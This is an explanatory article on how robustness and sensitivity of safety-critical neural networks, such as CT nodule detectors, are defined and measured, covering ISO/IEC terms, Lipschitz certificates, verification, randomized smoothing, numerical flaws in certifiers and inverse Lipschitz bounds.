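# Robustness versus sensitivity to input data in safety-critical neural networks

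## What do robustness and sensitivity mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. Once trained, it takes a list of measurements and may return a class ("nodule" or "no nodule"), a number (the width of an artery in millimetres) or an action (climb, brake, steer left). The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes an image classifier as a function that turns pixel intensities into a probability for each class and returns the most probable label.

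A neural network is robust if its output stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, when the input changes in a way that does not matter. It is sensitive if its output changes as it should when the input changes in a way that matters. A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage, as in cancer screening, aircraft collision avoidance or driverless cars. Such uses need both properties. In cancer screening, for example, a false alarm can lead to surgery on a healthy person, and a missed tumour can be fatal.

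A robust network gives the same answer for two chest CT scans that differ only in noise. Every scan contains some noise, so two scans of a patient taken in a row will differ even though nothing in the body has changed. The differences are in the density the scanner gives each pixel, measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. *Effects of tube voltage, radiation dose and adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction strength* describes a controlled version of this case, in which researchers put artificial nodules into a model of a human chest and scanned it five times at each setting without moving it. A sensitive network gives different answers for two scans of a patient when a small nodule has appeared in the lung between them.

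Robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a function that always returns "no nodule" is perfectly robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that even proving a network robust does not prove it correct. If the network is confidently wrong about a scan, the proof guarantees only that it stays wrong for all similar scans.

### How large is a change to the input?

A perturbation is a change to an input. For an image, it is a list δ of changes, one per pixel. Engineers usually measure its size in one of two ways. The Euclidean distance is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), so many tiny changes can add up to a large total. The largest-single-change distance is the largest |δᵢ|, regardless of how many pixels changed.

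Measurements from real scans show how the two distances rank the nodule and the noise. The screening scans used in *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection* had 512 × 512 pixels per slice and noise with an average standard deviation of 39.5 HU. The difference between two such scans has a standard deviation of 39.5 × √2, or about 56 HU, per pixel. Over all 262,144 pixels in a slice, the Euclidean distance is roughly 56 × 512, or 28,600 HU.

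A nodule 5 mm wide covers about 40 pixels if each pixel is 0.7 mm across. The lungs of the chest model held only air, which has a density of −1,000 HU. The model's solid nodules had a density of +100 HU, and its faintest hazy ones, which radiologists call ground-glass nodules, had a density of −800 HU. A solid nodule therefore changes about 40 pixels by 1,100 HU each, and a faint one by 200 HU each.

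| Difference between two slices | Euclidean distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | about 28,600 HU | about 260 HU |
| Solid 5 mm nodule | about 7,000 HU | 1,100 HU |
| Faint 5 mm nodule | about 1,300 HU | 200 HU |

These numbers are rough and assume bell-shaped noise of equal strength everywhere in the slice. By Euclidean distance, the harmless change is four times larger than the solid nodule and more than twenty times larger than the faint one. By the largest single change, the solid nodule stands out from the noise, but the faint one is still below it.

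Changes to an image can be measured in ways other than by pixel values. One example in the ISO/IEC standard is a rotation of up to 5 degrees, which alters many pixels but does not change what the image shows, such as a car.

### Gain, sensitivity and detection rate

Writers on neural networks use "sensitivity" to mean at least three things. Often they mean the size of an output change divided by the size of the input change that caused it, whether or not the change matters. This is better called gain. Brau and colleagues use "sensitivity" this way when they describe the Lipschitz constant, the largest gain between any two inputs, as a measure of a network's sensitivity. The second meaning is the correct response to a meaningful change, and the word is best kept for this. Doctors use it to mean the share of real cases that a test finds, which is more clearly called the "detection rate".

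A detection rate depends on the function the network computes, the score at which the detector raises an alarm, and the patients who happen to be in the test. In *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT*, a detector found 73.7% of nodules in independent test data. It found 77.2% of those at least 8 mm wide and 67.9% of those under 4 mm, though the confidence interval for the smallest nodules ran from 47.6% to 84.1%. The detection rate doesn't include false alarms, of which there were 40 in 136 scans without nodules.

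A simple hypothetical detector shows how the three quantities are connected. It computes a score by adding up weighted pixel values and raises an alarm above 0.5. A healthy slice scores 0.2. Along the pattern of pixels that a nodule changes, the gain is 0.0003 per HU of Euclidean distance. The faint nodule, at 1,300 HU, adds 0.39 and brings the score to 0.59, so the alarm goes off. If the gain along that pattern is halved, the same nodule adds only 0.195 and brings the score to 0.395, so the detector misses it. The solid nodule still adds about 1.05 and sets off the alarm. Over many patients, the detection rate falls because the detector misses faint nodules.

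Noise hardly disturbs this detector, even though the noise is so much larger, because nearly all of it lies outside the nodule's pattern. The part along the pattern is typically about 56 HU, which moves the score by 0.017. The detector's response depends on its gain in each direction, where a direction is a pattern of pixels changing together, and a single overall figure hides the differences between directions.

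Lowering the alarm threshold can sometimes restore the missed detections. If the gain has halved in every direction, noise also moves the score half as much, so a threshold of 0.35 gives the same alarms as before. If the gain has fallen only along the nodule's pattern, a lower threshold recovers the faint nodules but also causes more false alarms.

### The ISO definitions

The ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks uses its own terms, "stability" and "sensitivity". The 2022 draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC 24029-2) defines stability as the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which it varies. On their own, these definitions make the terms opposites, so no network could score well on both. The notes beneath them distinguish the terms by the kind of input change. Stability means not responding when the change is noise, while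 sensitivity means "responding to change when input change is informative".

The published text of August 2023 keeps the definitions but rewords the notes. The new note on stability is harmless. It describes a more stable network as less likely to change its output when the input changes are noise. The note on sensitivity wrongly describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This contradicts the definition directly above it and reverses the draft. "Less likely" looks like a slip for "more likely", probably copied from the note on stability. In July 2026, ISO's catalogue page still listed this first edition as current and showed no correction.

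Part 3, on statistical methods, adds another meaning. ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft defines sensitivity as either the ability to produce outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when the inputs vary, or the variation in the model's confidence. The first definition is robustness with a tolerance, which is close to the opposite of what the 2022 note described. The draft also uses the term inconsistently. In one passage, a model is "sensitive to small input changes" if its performance drops under noise, which treats gain as a fault. In another, the test for sensitivity is to add a positive phrase to a text and check that the model's confidence in a positive verdict rises, or at least does not fall by much. That is close to the correct response to a meaningful change. A claim of "high sensitivity under ISO/IEC 24029" could therefore describe a strength or a weakness. Voting on the draft had closed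 by June 2026, when ISO still listed the document as under development, so the wording may change.

### Random noise and adversarial examples

Two perturbations of the same size can have very different effects. Scanner noise points in a random direction, while a worst-case perturbation points in whichever direction changes the output most. When a worst-case perturbation produces a wrong answer, the result is called an adversarial example. Brau and colleagues stress that the theory does not require a deliberate attack. They treat adversarial examples as the worst-case version of noise, easy to compute but unlikely to occur by chance unless the perturbation is large.

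For a detector that adds up weighted inputs, the difference between worst-case and random perturbations is easy to calculate. A perturbation aligned with the weights has its full effect on the score. A random one of the same length has only about 1/√n of that effect, where n is the number of inputs, because most of it lies in directions that do not change the score. With 2,500 inputs, the factor is 1/50. In a worked example of this kind, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations (2015)* finds that random noise must be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case perturbation to cause errors. This ratio is below 50 because the calculation counts noise as harmful once one random draw in a hundred changes the answer. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers and found the same tolerance of random noise, provided the boundary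 between classes does not curve too sharply.

In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) compared random and deliberately harmful changes to the input of a network that tells two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans with 96% accuracy. For each input value, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the error, then shifted every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction. Shifts of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations of the image intensity flipped 6.9%, 56.7% and 74.3% of predictions, while random changes of the same sizes flipped none. At the largest size, 98.5% of meningioma predictions flipped, against 53.7% for glioma. Their method takes a single step, so a more thorough search might flip more predictions. The result for random noise holds only for those three small sizes.

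A test with random noise therefore gives little information about the worst case. Neither test reveals the opposite fault, in which the correct answer changes but the output does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found both faults in the same networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018).

### Classes and numbers

Brau and colleagues call a classifier f robust at an input x, up to size ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance ε of x. A regression network, which outputs a number, will almost never return exactly the same number for two different inputs, so defining its robustness also requires a tolerance for changes in the output.

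Turning a number into a class can make a steady measurement look unsteady. Bunk, Bruins Slot and colleagues (2026), in *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans*, ran commercial software on pairs of scans from 1,436 people, taken at most 120 days apart. Calcium volumes in the heart's arteries agreed very well across the pairs, with a correlation measure of 0.93 out of 1. But when the researchers sorted the volumes into four severity grades, with cut-offs at 0, 100 and 300 mm³, only 72.6% of people received the same grade twice, because a trivial difference in volume can change the grade close to a cut-off. The two measurements of the widest part of the ascending aorta differed by 0.8 mm on average, and 97.6% of people stayed on the same side of the 45 mm limit, largely because few of them were near it. Some of these differences may be real changes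 in the body between scans, but the software's output isn't enough to determine whether they are.

### Why mathematics cannot say which changes matter

Any claim of robustness needs an operating domain, the set of inputs and conditions for which engineers design and approve a system. The ISO/IEC standard describes a domain by measurable attributes. For face detection, these might be a face at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of it visible. For a CT network, they would include dose, slice thickness and noise level. Noise level alone can vary considerably. The Japanese screening scans averaged 63.9 HU of noise in 2015 and later averaged 39.5 HU under different settings. But a domain only determines which scans are valid inputs, and it includes both the scan with the nodule and the scan without it.

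The two common distances in the table of noise and nodules are not always small for harmless changes and large for important ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a more vivid example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch in place.

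They also proved that finding a distance measure that always places an input closer to inputs with the same true label than to inputs with a different one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, an engineer could store one correctly labelled scan of each class, give every new scan the label of the nearest stored scan, and never make a mistake. The usual definition of an adversarial example avoids this problem by assuming that no perturbation below a chosen size changes the true label, but that assumption can be false.

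People who understand the task have to decide which differences in the input matter. In the Japanese study, a radiologist with 15 years of experience decided which nodules were real, drawing on the reports of two colleagues. The radiologist counted only nodules wider than 4 mm, a limit based on a screening guideline and earlier studies. The pixel values don't change abruptly at 4 mm. A network that doesn't flag a 5 mm nodule has missed a case under this limit, but it would be robust if the limit were 6 mm.

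## How is robustness to input changes measured?

Engineers measure robustness in two main ways. They can start from the derivative and prove a limit on how fast the output changes with the input, or they can perturb many inputs and count how often the network fails.

### From the derivative to the Lipschitz constant

For a function of one number, the derivative is the gain for very small changes. If the derivative at some input is 3, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. A network has many inputs and often several outputs, so it has a table of derivatives, called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Adding a small perturbation vector δ to the inputs changes the outputs by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at the original inputs.

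The local gain is the length of Jδ divided by the length of δ, and it depends on the direction of δ. Suppose the Jacobian J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1). The network then triples a small change to the first input and shrinks a small change to the second to a tenth of its size. The largest local gain over all directions, here 3, is the spectral norm of J.

A Jacobian describes the network at only one input, and the gain may be much higher a short distance away. The Lipschitz constant covers input changes of any size. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it through the inequality ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖, where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The constant is the smallest K that satisfies the inequality for every pair of inputs u and v. For a smooth function, it equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere,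 because the output cannot change faster between u and v than at the steepest point on the line between them.

A local Lipschitz constant applies the same inequality only to inputs in a chosen region, and it can be far smaller than the global one. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is steepest at zero. Its slope there is 1/4, which is therefore its global constant. For inputs above 4, the slope never exceeds 0.018, so the local constant is about fourteen times smaller. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid's global constant as 1, which is a valid upper bound but four times the actual value.

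Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, x² gets steeper without limit as x grows. Standard attention layers, which large language models use to weigh parts of their input against each other, also have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built from these layers) that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

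### Why the layer-by-layer bound is loose

If a network's first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The biases do not affect distances, and ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

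The product is usually much too large, because it is computed as if every layer amplified the same direction. Consider a layer that doubles its first input and halves its second, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers return positive inputs unchanged, and their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the true constant is still 1.

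Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. Methods that analyse several layers together give tighter bounds than the product but take much more computing time.

A bound that is too small produces false guarantees, while one that is too large only understates robustness, so it matters whether software underestimates or overestimates the spectral norm of each layer. The popular method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below. It repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector, which gradually turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. For example, a matrix that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. Starting from a vector with two equal components, power iteration gives estimates of 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997.

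Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the repeated squaring with further roots. For the same matrix, the successive results are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, all above the true norm. For this reason, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) chose Gram iteration in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. Simple formulas also give upper bounds, but in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that they overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. This inflated the product over all the layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, too much to certify anything.

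### The certified radius

With an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant, one run of the network is enough to find a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. A classifier scores each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its margin M is the gap between the two highest scores. A perturbation δ moves the list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖δ‖.

The prediction changes most easily if the top score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount a. The scores have then moved a distance of √(a² + a²), or a√2, and the gap has closed by 2a. The gap therefore closes by at most √2 times the distance the scores move, which makes at most √2 × L‖δ‖. The predicted class cannot change while this is less than M, so the certified radius is

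r = M / (L√2).

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a single image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction, and its certified radius is about 0.24. From that radius, the formula gives a margin of only 0.24 × √2, or about 0.34.

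A large margin is not evidence of robustness when the Lipschitz constant is unknown. The ordinary network's margin is thirty times larger, but its answer changes at less than a third of the distance. Its margin falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2, or roughly 100.

A radius of 0.24 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values changes each by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A perturbation of the same length concentrated in one value changes that value by nearly a quarter of its range.

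The √2 drops out of the formula for the hypothetical nodule detector described earlier, because the detector compares one score with an alarm threshold of 0.5 and has no rival score that could rise. A healthy slice scores 0.2, which is 0.3 below the threshold. If all the detector's weights lie along the nodule's pattern, its Lipschitz constant is 0.0003 per HU and the certified radius is 0.3/0.0003, or 1,000 HU. The certificate has to cover the worst direction, so ordinary scanner noise, at about 28,600 HU, lies far outside this radius even though it hardly moves the score.

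A certifier can often improve on the general formula by directly bounding the gap between each pair of class scores. Tobler and colleagues multiply the spectral norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights in the last layer. This gives a separate constant for each pair of classes. An input passes at distance ε if its top score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε times the constant for that pair.

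### Robust accuracy

A robustness radius applies to one input. To describe a whole network, researchers fix a distance ε and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less. At ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they bound robust accuracy from below and above. Certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least ε, is a lower bound because some inputs without a certificate may still be robust. An attack, which searches for a perturbation that changes the answer, gives an upper bound because a better search might find more failures. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that the gap between the two bounds often stays large and that methods which improve one rarely improve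 the other.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tobler and colleagues certified that 95.74% of a network's answers were stable at a distance of 0.3, counting both right and wrong answers. Their attacks put the upper limit only 1.72 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.141, they certified 46.12%. Murray later attacked the same network and changed at least 33.4% of its answers, which leaves 20.5% neither certified nor changed.

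The CIFAR-10 network had an ordinary accuracy of 57.7% and a certified robust accuracy of 35.95%. These figures are low partly because the network has a simple design. Tobler and colleagues cite a certified robust accuracy of 78.1% at the same distance for more advanced networks, though that figure was obtained without a formally verified certifier.

### The Lipschitz star

A partial Lipschitz constant measures the largest gain when one input, or one group of inputs, varies and the rest stay fixed. It can be used to identify which inputs the output is most sensitive to, which a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network cannot. This matters most when the inputs are different quantities, such as a speed, a distance and a delay.

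The Lipschitz star is a chart of these constants with one arm for each input. For each arm, a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the other inputs may vary. At 1, all inputs count equally, so every arm has the length of the global constant and the star is a regular polygon. As the setting approaches 0, each arm shrinks to the partial constant of its own input. Engineers first rescale the inputs to a common spread because changing an input's units would otherwise change the star's shape.

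The star's developers tested it on a known function of three inputs, for which they could calculate the correct constants. They trained one network normally and another with a limit on the spectral norm of each layer, chosen to bring that network's global constant close to the function's.

| Input allowed to vary | True function | Normal training | Limited spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
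| Second | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| Third | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| All three | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |

The second network's global constant is 141.2, very close to the right value of 141.4. However, its partial constants show that it may respond almost seven times too strongly to the first input, cannot respond strongly enough to the second where the output should change fastest, and may respond too strongly to the third. The normally trained network is much worse on the first input, with a constant of 133.9 instead of 1. Both networks had average errors below 1% of the output's range, so an accuracy test would hardly have distinguished them. The networks' constants are upper bounds, so their true gains may be somewhat lower.

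The developers also applied the star to a network that predicts how long a flight will take, which is part of an air-traffic system by the aerospace company Thales. The network's inputs include speed, departure delay, an initial estimate of the flight time and the positions of the two airports. Flight distance and the initial estimate had the longest arms, which is reasonable because longer routes take more time and the network's job is to refine the initial estimate. A long arm is not a fault if the input ought to matter, so an engineer has to compare the star with what is known about the task.

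### Verification

A Lipschitz certificate may fail for a robust input because the constant is too large. Complete verification avoids this by analysing the network exactly. The verifier takes a network, an input and a distance, and either proves that no perturbation within that distance changes the network's answer or returns one that does.

Exact analysis is slow because of the ReLU functions. Each one either passes its input on or returns zero. Once the verifier has fixed which happens at every neuron, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But if 30 neurons could do either within the distance, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Good solvers rule out many of them at once, but the problem is NP-complete and the time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification is too slow to run alongside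 a large network while it is in use.

Incomplete verifiers save time by checking a simpler, larger set that contains every possible output. If all outputs in this set give the same class, the classification is stable. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown", since the outputs that give a different class may be ones the network never produces. For example, suppose two neurons both carry the same value x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron allows anything from −2 to 2, because it doesn't record that the two values are equal. More precise methods track such relationships but require more computation.

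A Lipschitz certificate is a form of incomplete verification that takes very little computation. Once a network's Lipschitz constants are known, the certifier of Tobler and colleagues needs about 8 milliseconds per input, however large the network is. They quote typical times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for other methods on comparable networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, even one whose internal structure is unknown. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on them, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so each class's share of the votes can't change abruptly.

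If the winning class receives a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up a share p₂, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Ψ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz certificate. After the Ψ⁻¹ conversion, the vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier does.

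The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from samples. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports that this can take as many as 100,000 samples per input and that researchers usually accept an error rate of about 0.1%, which allows for about ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000. Sampling also limits the radius, because the true share might be slightly below 100% even if all 100,000 votes agree. At this error rate, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A larger radius requires stronger noise, which may hide details the classifier needs.

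The certificate covers only the voting classifier, so an engineer who smooths a network for testing but deploys the original has no guarantee about the deployed network.

### Estimating failure rates from random samples

Sampling can also answer a less demanding question, namely how often random perturbations of a given size cause an error. Mu and Lim use an exact binomial test. Suppose a tester draws n random perturbations and sees k errors. If the true error rate were κ, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer would be

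Σ (n choose i) κⁱ (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

When this probability is below a chosen level such as 5%, the tester concludes that the true rate is below κ. If there are no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − κ)ⁿ. At the 5% level, it then takes 299 samples to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Safety-critical uses often need very low error rates, so testing them this way can require a very large number of samples.

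Mu and Lim combine such tests into one figure for a whole network, which they call tower robustness. It is the probability that the network is right on a random perturbation of a random test input. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, the best of their six networks had a lower bound of just over 90.6%. Its training had focused on the worst of a set of random perturbations. A network with adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbations that a search can find, reached slightly more than 80%. A third network, trained to make its robustness easy to prove, had one of the lowest scores. The ranking of networks therefore depends on whether robustness is measured on typical perturbations or the worst one.

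Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how a network's error grows with noise. They add bell-shaped noise to each numerical input, with a standard deviation of σ times that input's spread, and calculate the network's average squared error over the test data. They repeat this many times and find θ, the value that the error stays below in 95% of trials. A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, for values of σ from 0 to 1. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for systems whose internal structure the tester can't see.

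The curves for the five data sets closely fit an S-shape. The error grows slowly at first, then steeply, and would level off once noise dominated the input. The error doubled at σ = 0.303 for a network that diagnoses breast cancer from measurements of cell nuclei, and at σ = 0.153 for handwritten digits. For a network that detects heart disease, it had not quite doubled even at σ = 1.

The heart-disease network looks the most robust by this measure, but it also had the largest error without noise. Its error was 0.106, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong), compared with 0.014 for the digits, and a smaller error takes much less noise to double. The researchers also left 19 of its 28 inputs unchanged because they were categories. A flat curve doesn't by itself show that a network works well, since a function that ignored its inputs would also have one.

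Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index that removes the curves' heights and compares only their shapes. A network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year ranks first, with 0.99 out of 1, even though its error doubled at σ = 0.055, a lower noise level than for any other network. Its fitted curve rises to about 240 times the original error, so a doubling is barely visible once the height is removed. The noise level at which the error doubles is more useful to an engineer, provided the original error is reported with it.

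| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Upper bound on robust accuracy | A better attack may find more failures |
| Complete verification | Proof or counterexample | Time can grow exponentially |
| Incomplete verification | Proof or "unknown" | Fails on some robust inputs |
| Lipschitz certificate | Proven radius from one run | Loose constants give small radii |
| Randomized smoothing | Radius with a small chance of error | Up to 100,000 runs per input |
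| Random sampling | Failure rate or typical error | Can miss rare, harmful perturbations |

### Numerical errors in certificates

Software that certifies a network's robustness can be wrong even when the proof it applies is correct. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had published. In the worst demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of 10,000 MNIST test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of those certified images.

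The cause was a small bug in power iteration. After each step, the software divides the vector by its length to rescale it to 1, first adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are so small that the length is far below 10⁻⁹, the added number makes up most of the divisor, so the vector shrinks with every step and the software reports too small a Lipschitz constant. To exploit this, the researchers repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier while doubling those in the next. The changes cancel, so the network's answers stayed practically the same while its reported Lipschitz constant fell sharply.

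A separate flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a limited number of digits. For weights of around 10⁻³⁸, rounding made the calculated Lipschitz constant exactly zero, so the certifier certified every answer as robust at every distance. The third flaw was in how the certifier handled ties. If all classes had the same score, it declared the answer robust at any distance, although a tie is the least stable answer possible.

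These flaws are most dangerous when an outsider supplies the network or chooses its inputs. For a network that Tobler and colleagues trained themselves, the faulty certifier approved 95.76% of MNIST answers at a distance of 0.3, and their own certifier approved 95.74%. Their certifier calculates with exact fractions, and they proved its code correct with a program verifier.

Even that certifier can issue false certificates, because its proof assumes the network also calculates exactly. Murray searched for inputs where rounding inside the network breaks the guarantee. He found them for normally trained networks only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter. He found none among the test images at the usual test distances.

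Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the common 32-bit format can only store numbers around a million in steps of about 0.06, so rounding errors outweigh small differences between scores. The altered network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

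Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores, both at the input and anywhere within the distance, and requires a margin large enough to cover this too. The stricter check rejected every false certificate he had found. It reduced the share of certified answers only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have many more values, so the possible rounding error is large compared with the small distance being certified. Using measurements from a more precise run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%.

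### Stable wrong answers

A sound certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. One of Murray's networks sorts simulated particle collisions into two classes. With the check that allows for rounding, 76.76% of its answers on 500,000 test cases were certifiably stable, but only 59.13% were both stable and correct. So about 88,000 answers (17.6%) were wrong but had a valid certificate.

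A certified radius can also be too large. The nodule detector's radius for a healthy slice was 1,000 HU, and a faint nodule changes the slice by 1,300 HU, enough to set off the alarm. Halving the detector's gain in every direction lowers the healthy slice's score to 0.1. With the threshold still at 0.5, the radius grows to 0.4/0.00015, or about 2,700 HU. The slice with the faint nodule now lies inside the radius, so the certificate guarantees that the detector will miss the nodule. Ruling out this fault requires a lower bound on the gain for changes that matter.

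## How is the required response to meaningful changes measured?

A constant function passes every test of stability. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 and its certified radius is infinite. Wrong answers lower its robust accuracy, but only in proportion to how often they occur in the test data. If 1% of the people screened have a nodule, a detector that always returns "no nodule" has a robust accuracy of 99% at every perturbation distance. Engineers therefore need a second measure that gets worse when a network fails to respond to meaningful changes.

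### The inverse Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on gain, and the inverse Lipschitz bound is a lower limit. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks*, call a function f bi-Lipschitz if there are positive numbers L₁ and L₂ such that

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The right-hand inequality is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The left-hand one guarantees that the outputs for two different inputs are at least L₁ times as far apart as the inputs.

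The earlier network, which triples its first input and shrinks its second to a tenth, has L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 3, so two inputs a distance of 1 apart give outputs between 0.1 and 3 apart. The ratio L₂/L₁, known as the distortion, is 30. If the network ignored its second input, L₁ would be 0.

A positive L₁ also makes it possible to recover the input from the output. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) gives the Lipschitz constant of the inverse function as 1/L₁. In the example this is 10, so an error of 0.01 in the output causes an error of at most 0.1 in the recovered input.

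A whole classifier can't satisfy the two-sided condition, because any continuous function that turns 262,144 pixel values into two scores gives some different scans the same scores, so L₁ is 0. Researchers usually apply the condition instead to the network's features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute and the output layer turns into an answer. Even this is often only an approximation, because most networks have fewer features than inputs.

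The condition also applies to every change, including harmless ones. In the CT example, scanner noise has a Euclidean size of about 28,600 HU, so it must move the features by at least 28,600 × L₁. The faint nodule, at 1,300 HU, can move them by at most 1,300 × L₂. So the nodule can move the features further than the noise does only if the distortion is above 22. A distortion near 1 preserves distances best, but it would guarantee that noise moves the features much further than the nodule does.

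A domain expert therefore has to supply a distance that reflects what matters in the task. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that this is difficult for data with many inputs. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a distance that is above zero only when two inputs differ in meaning. Such a distance would solve the problem by giving noise a size of zero, but nobody has one for CT scans.

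Finding the exact constants is NP-hard, as is finding the Lipschitz constant alone. Disproving a claimed lower bound L₁ is easier, since one pair of inputs with a smaller gain is enough.

### Feature collapse

The two-sided condition is mainly used to help a network flag inputs outside its operating domain. Many methods do this by measuring how far an input's features are from those of the training data. They fail if the network gives a new kind of input the same features as a familiar one, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse.

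Suppose the two-input network's second input was always close to 0 in training, and a broken sensor now sends 50. With a gain of 0.1, the second feature moves by 5, which is easy to notice. With a gain of 0, the features are exactly those of a normal input. The output layer receives only the features, so no design of that layer can distinguish the faulty input from a normal one.

Ordinary training can cause features to collapse because it optimizes a network only to separate the classes in the training data, so the network can discard information that doesn't help with this. Accuracy tests don't reveal the collapse. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks with equal accuracy on a simple two-class problem differed in whether their features had collapsed.

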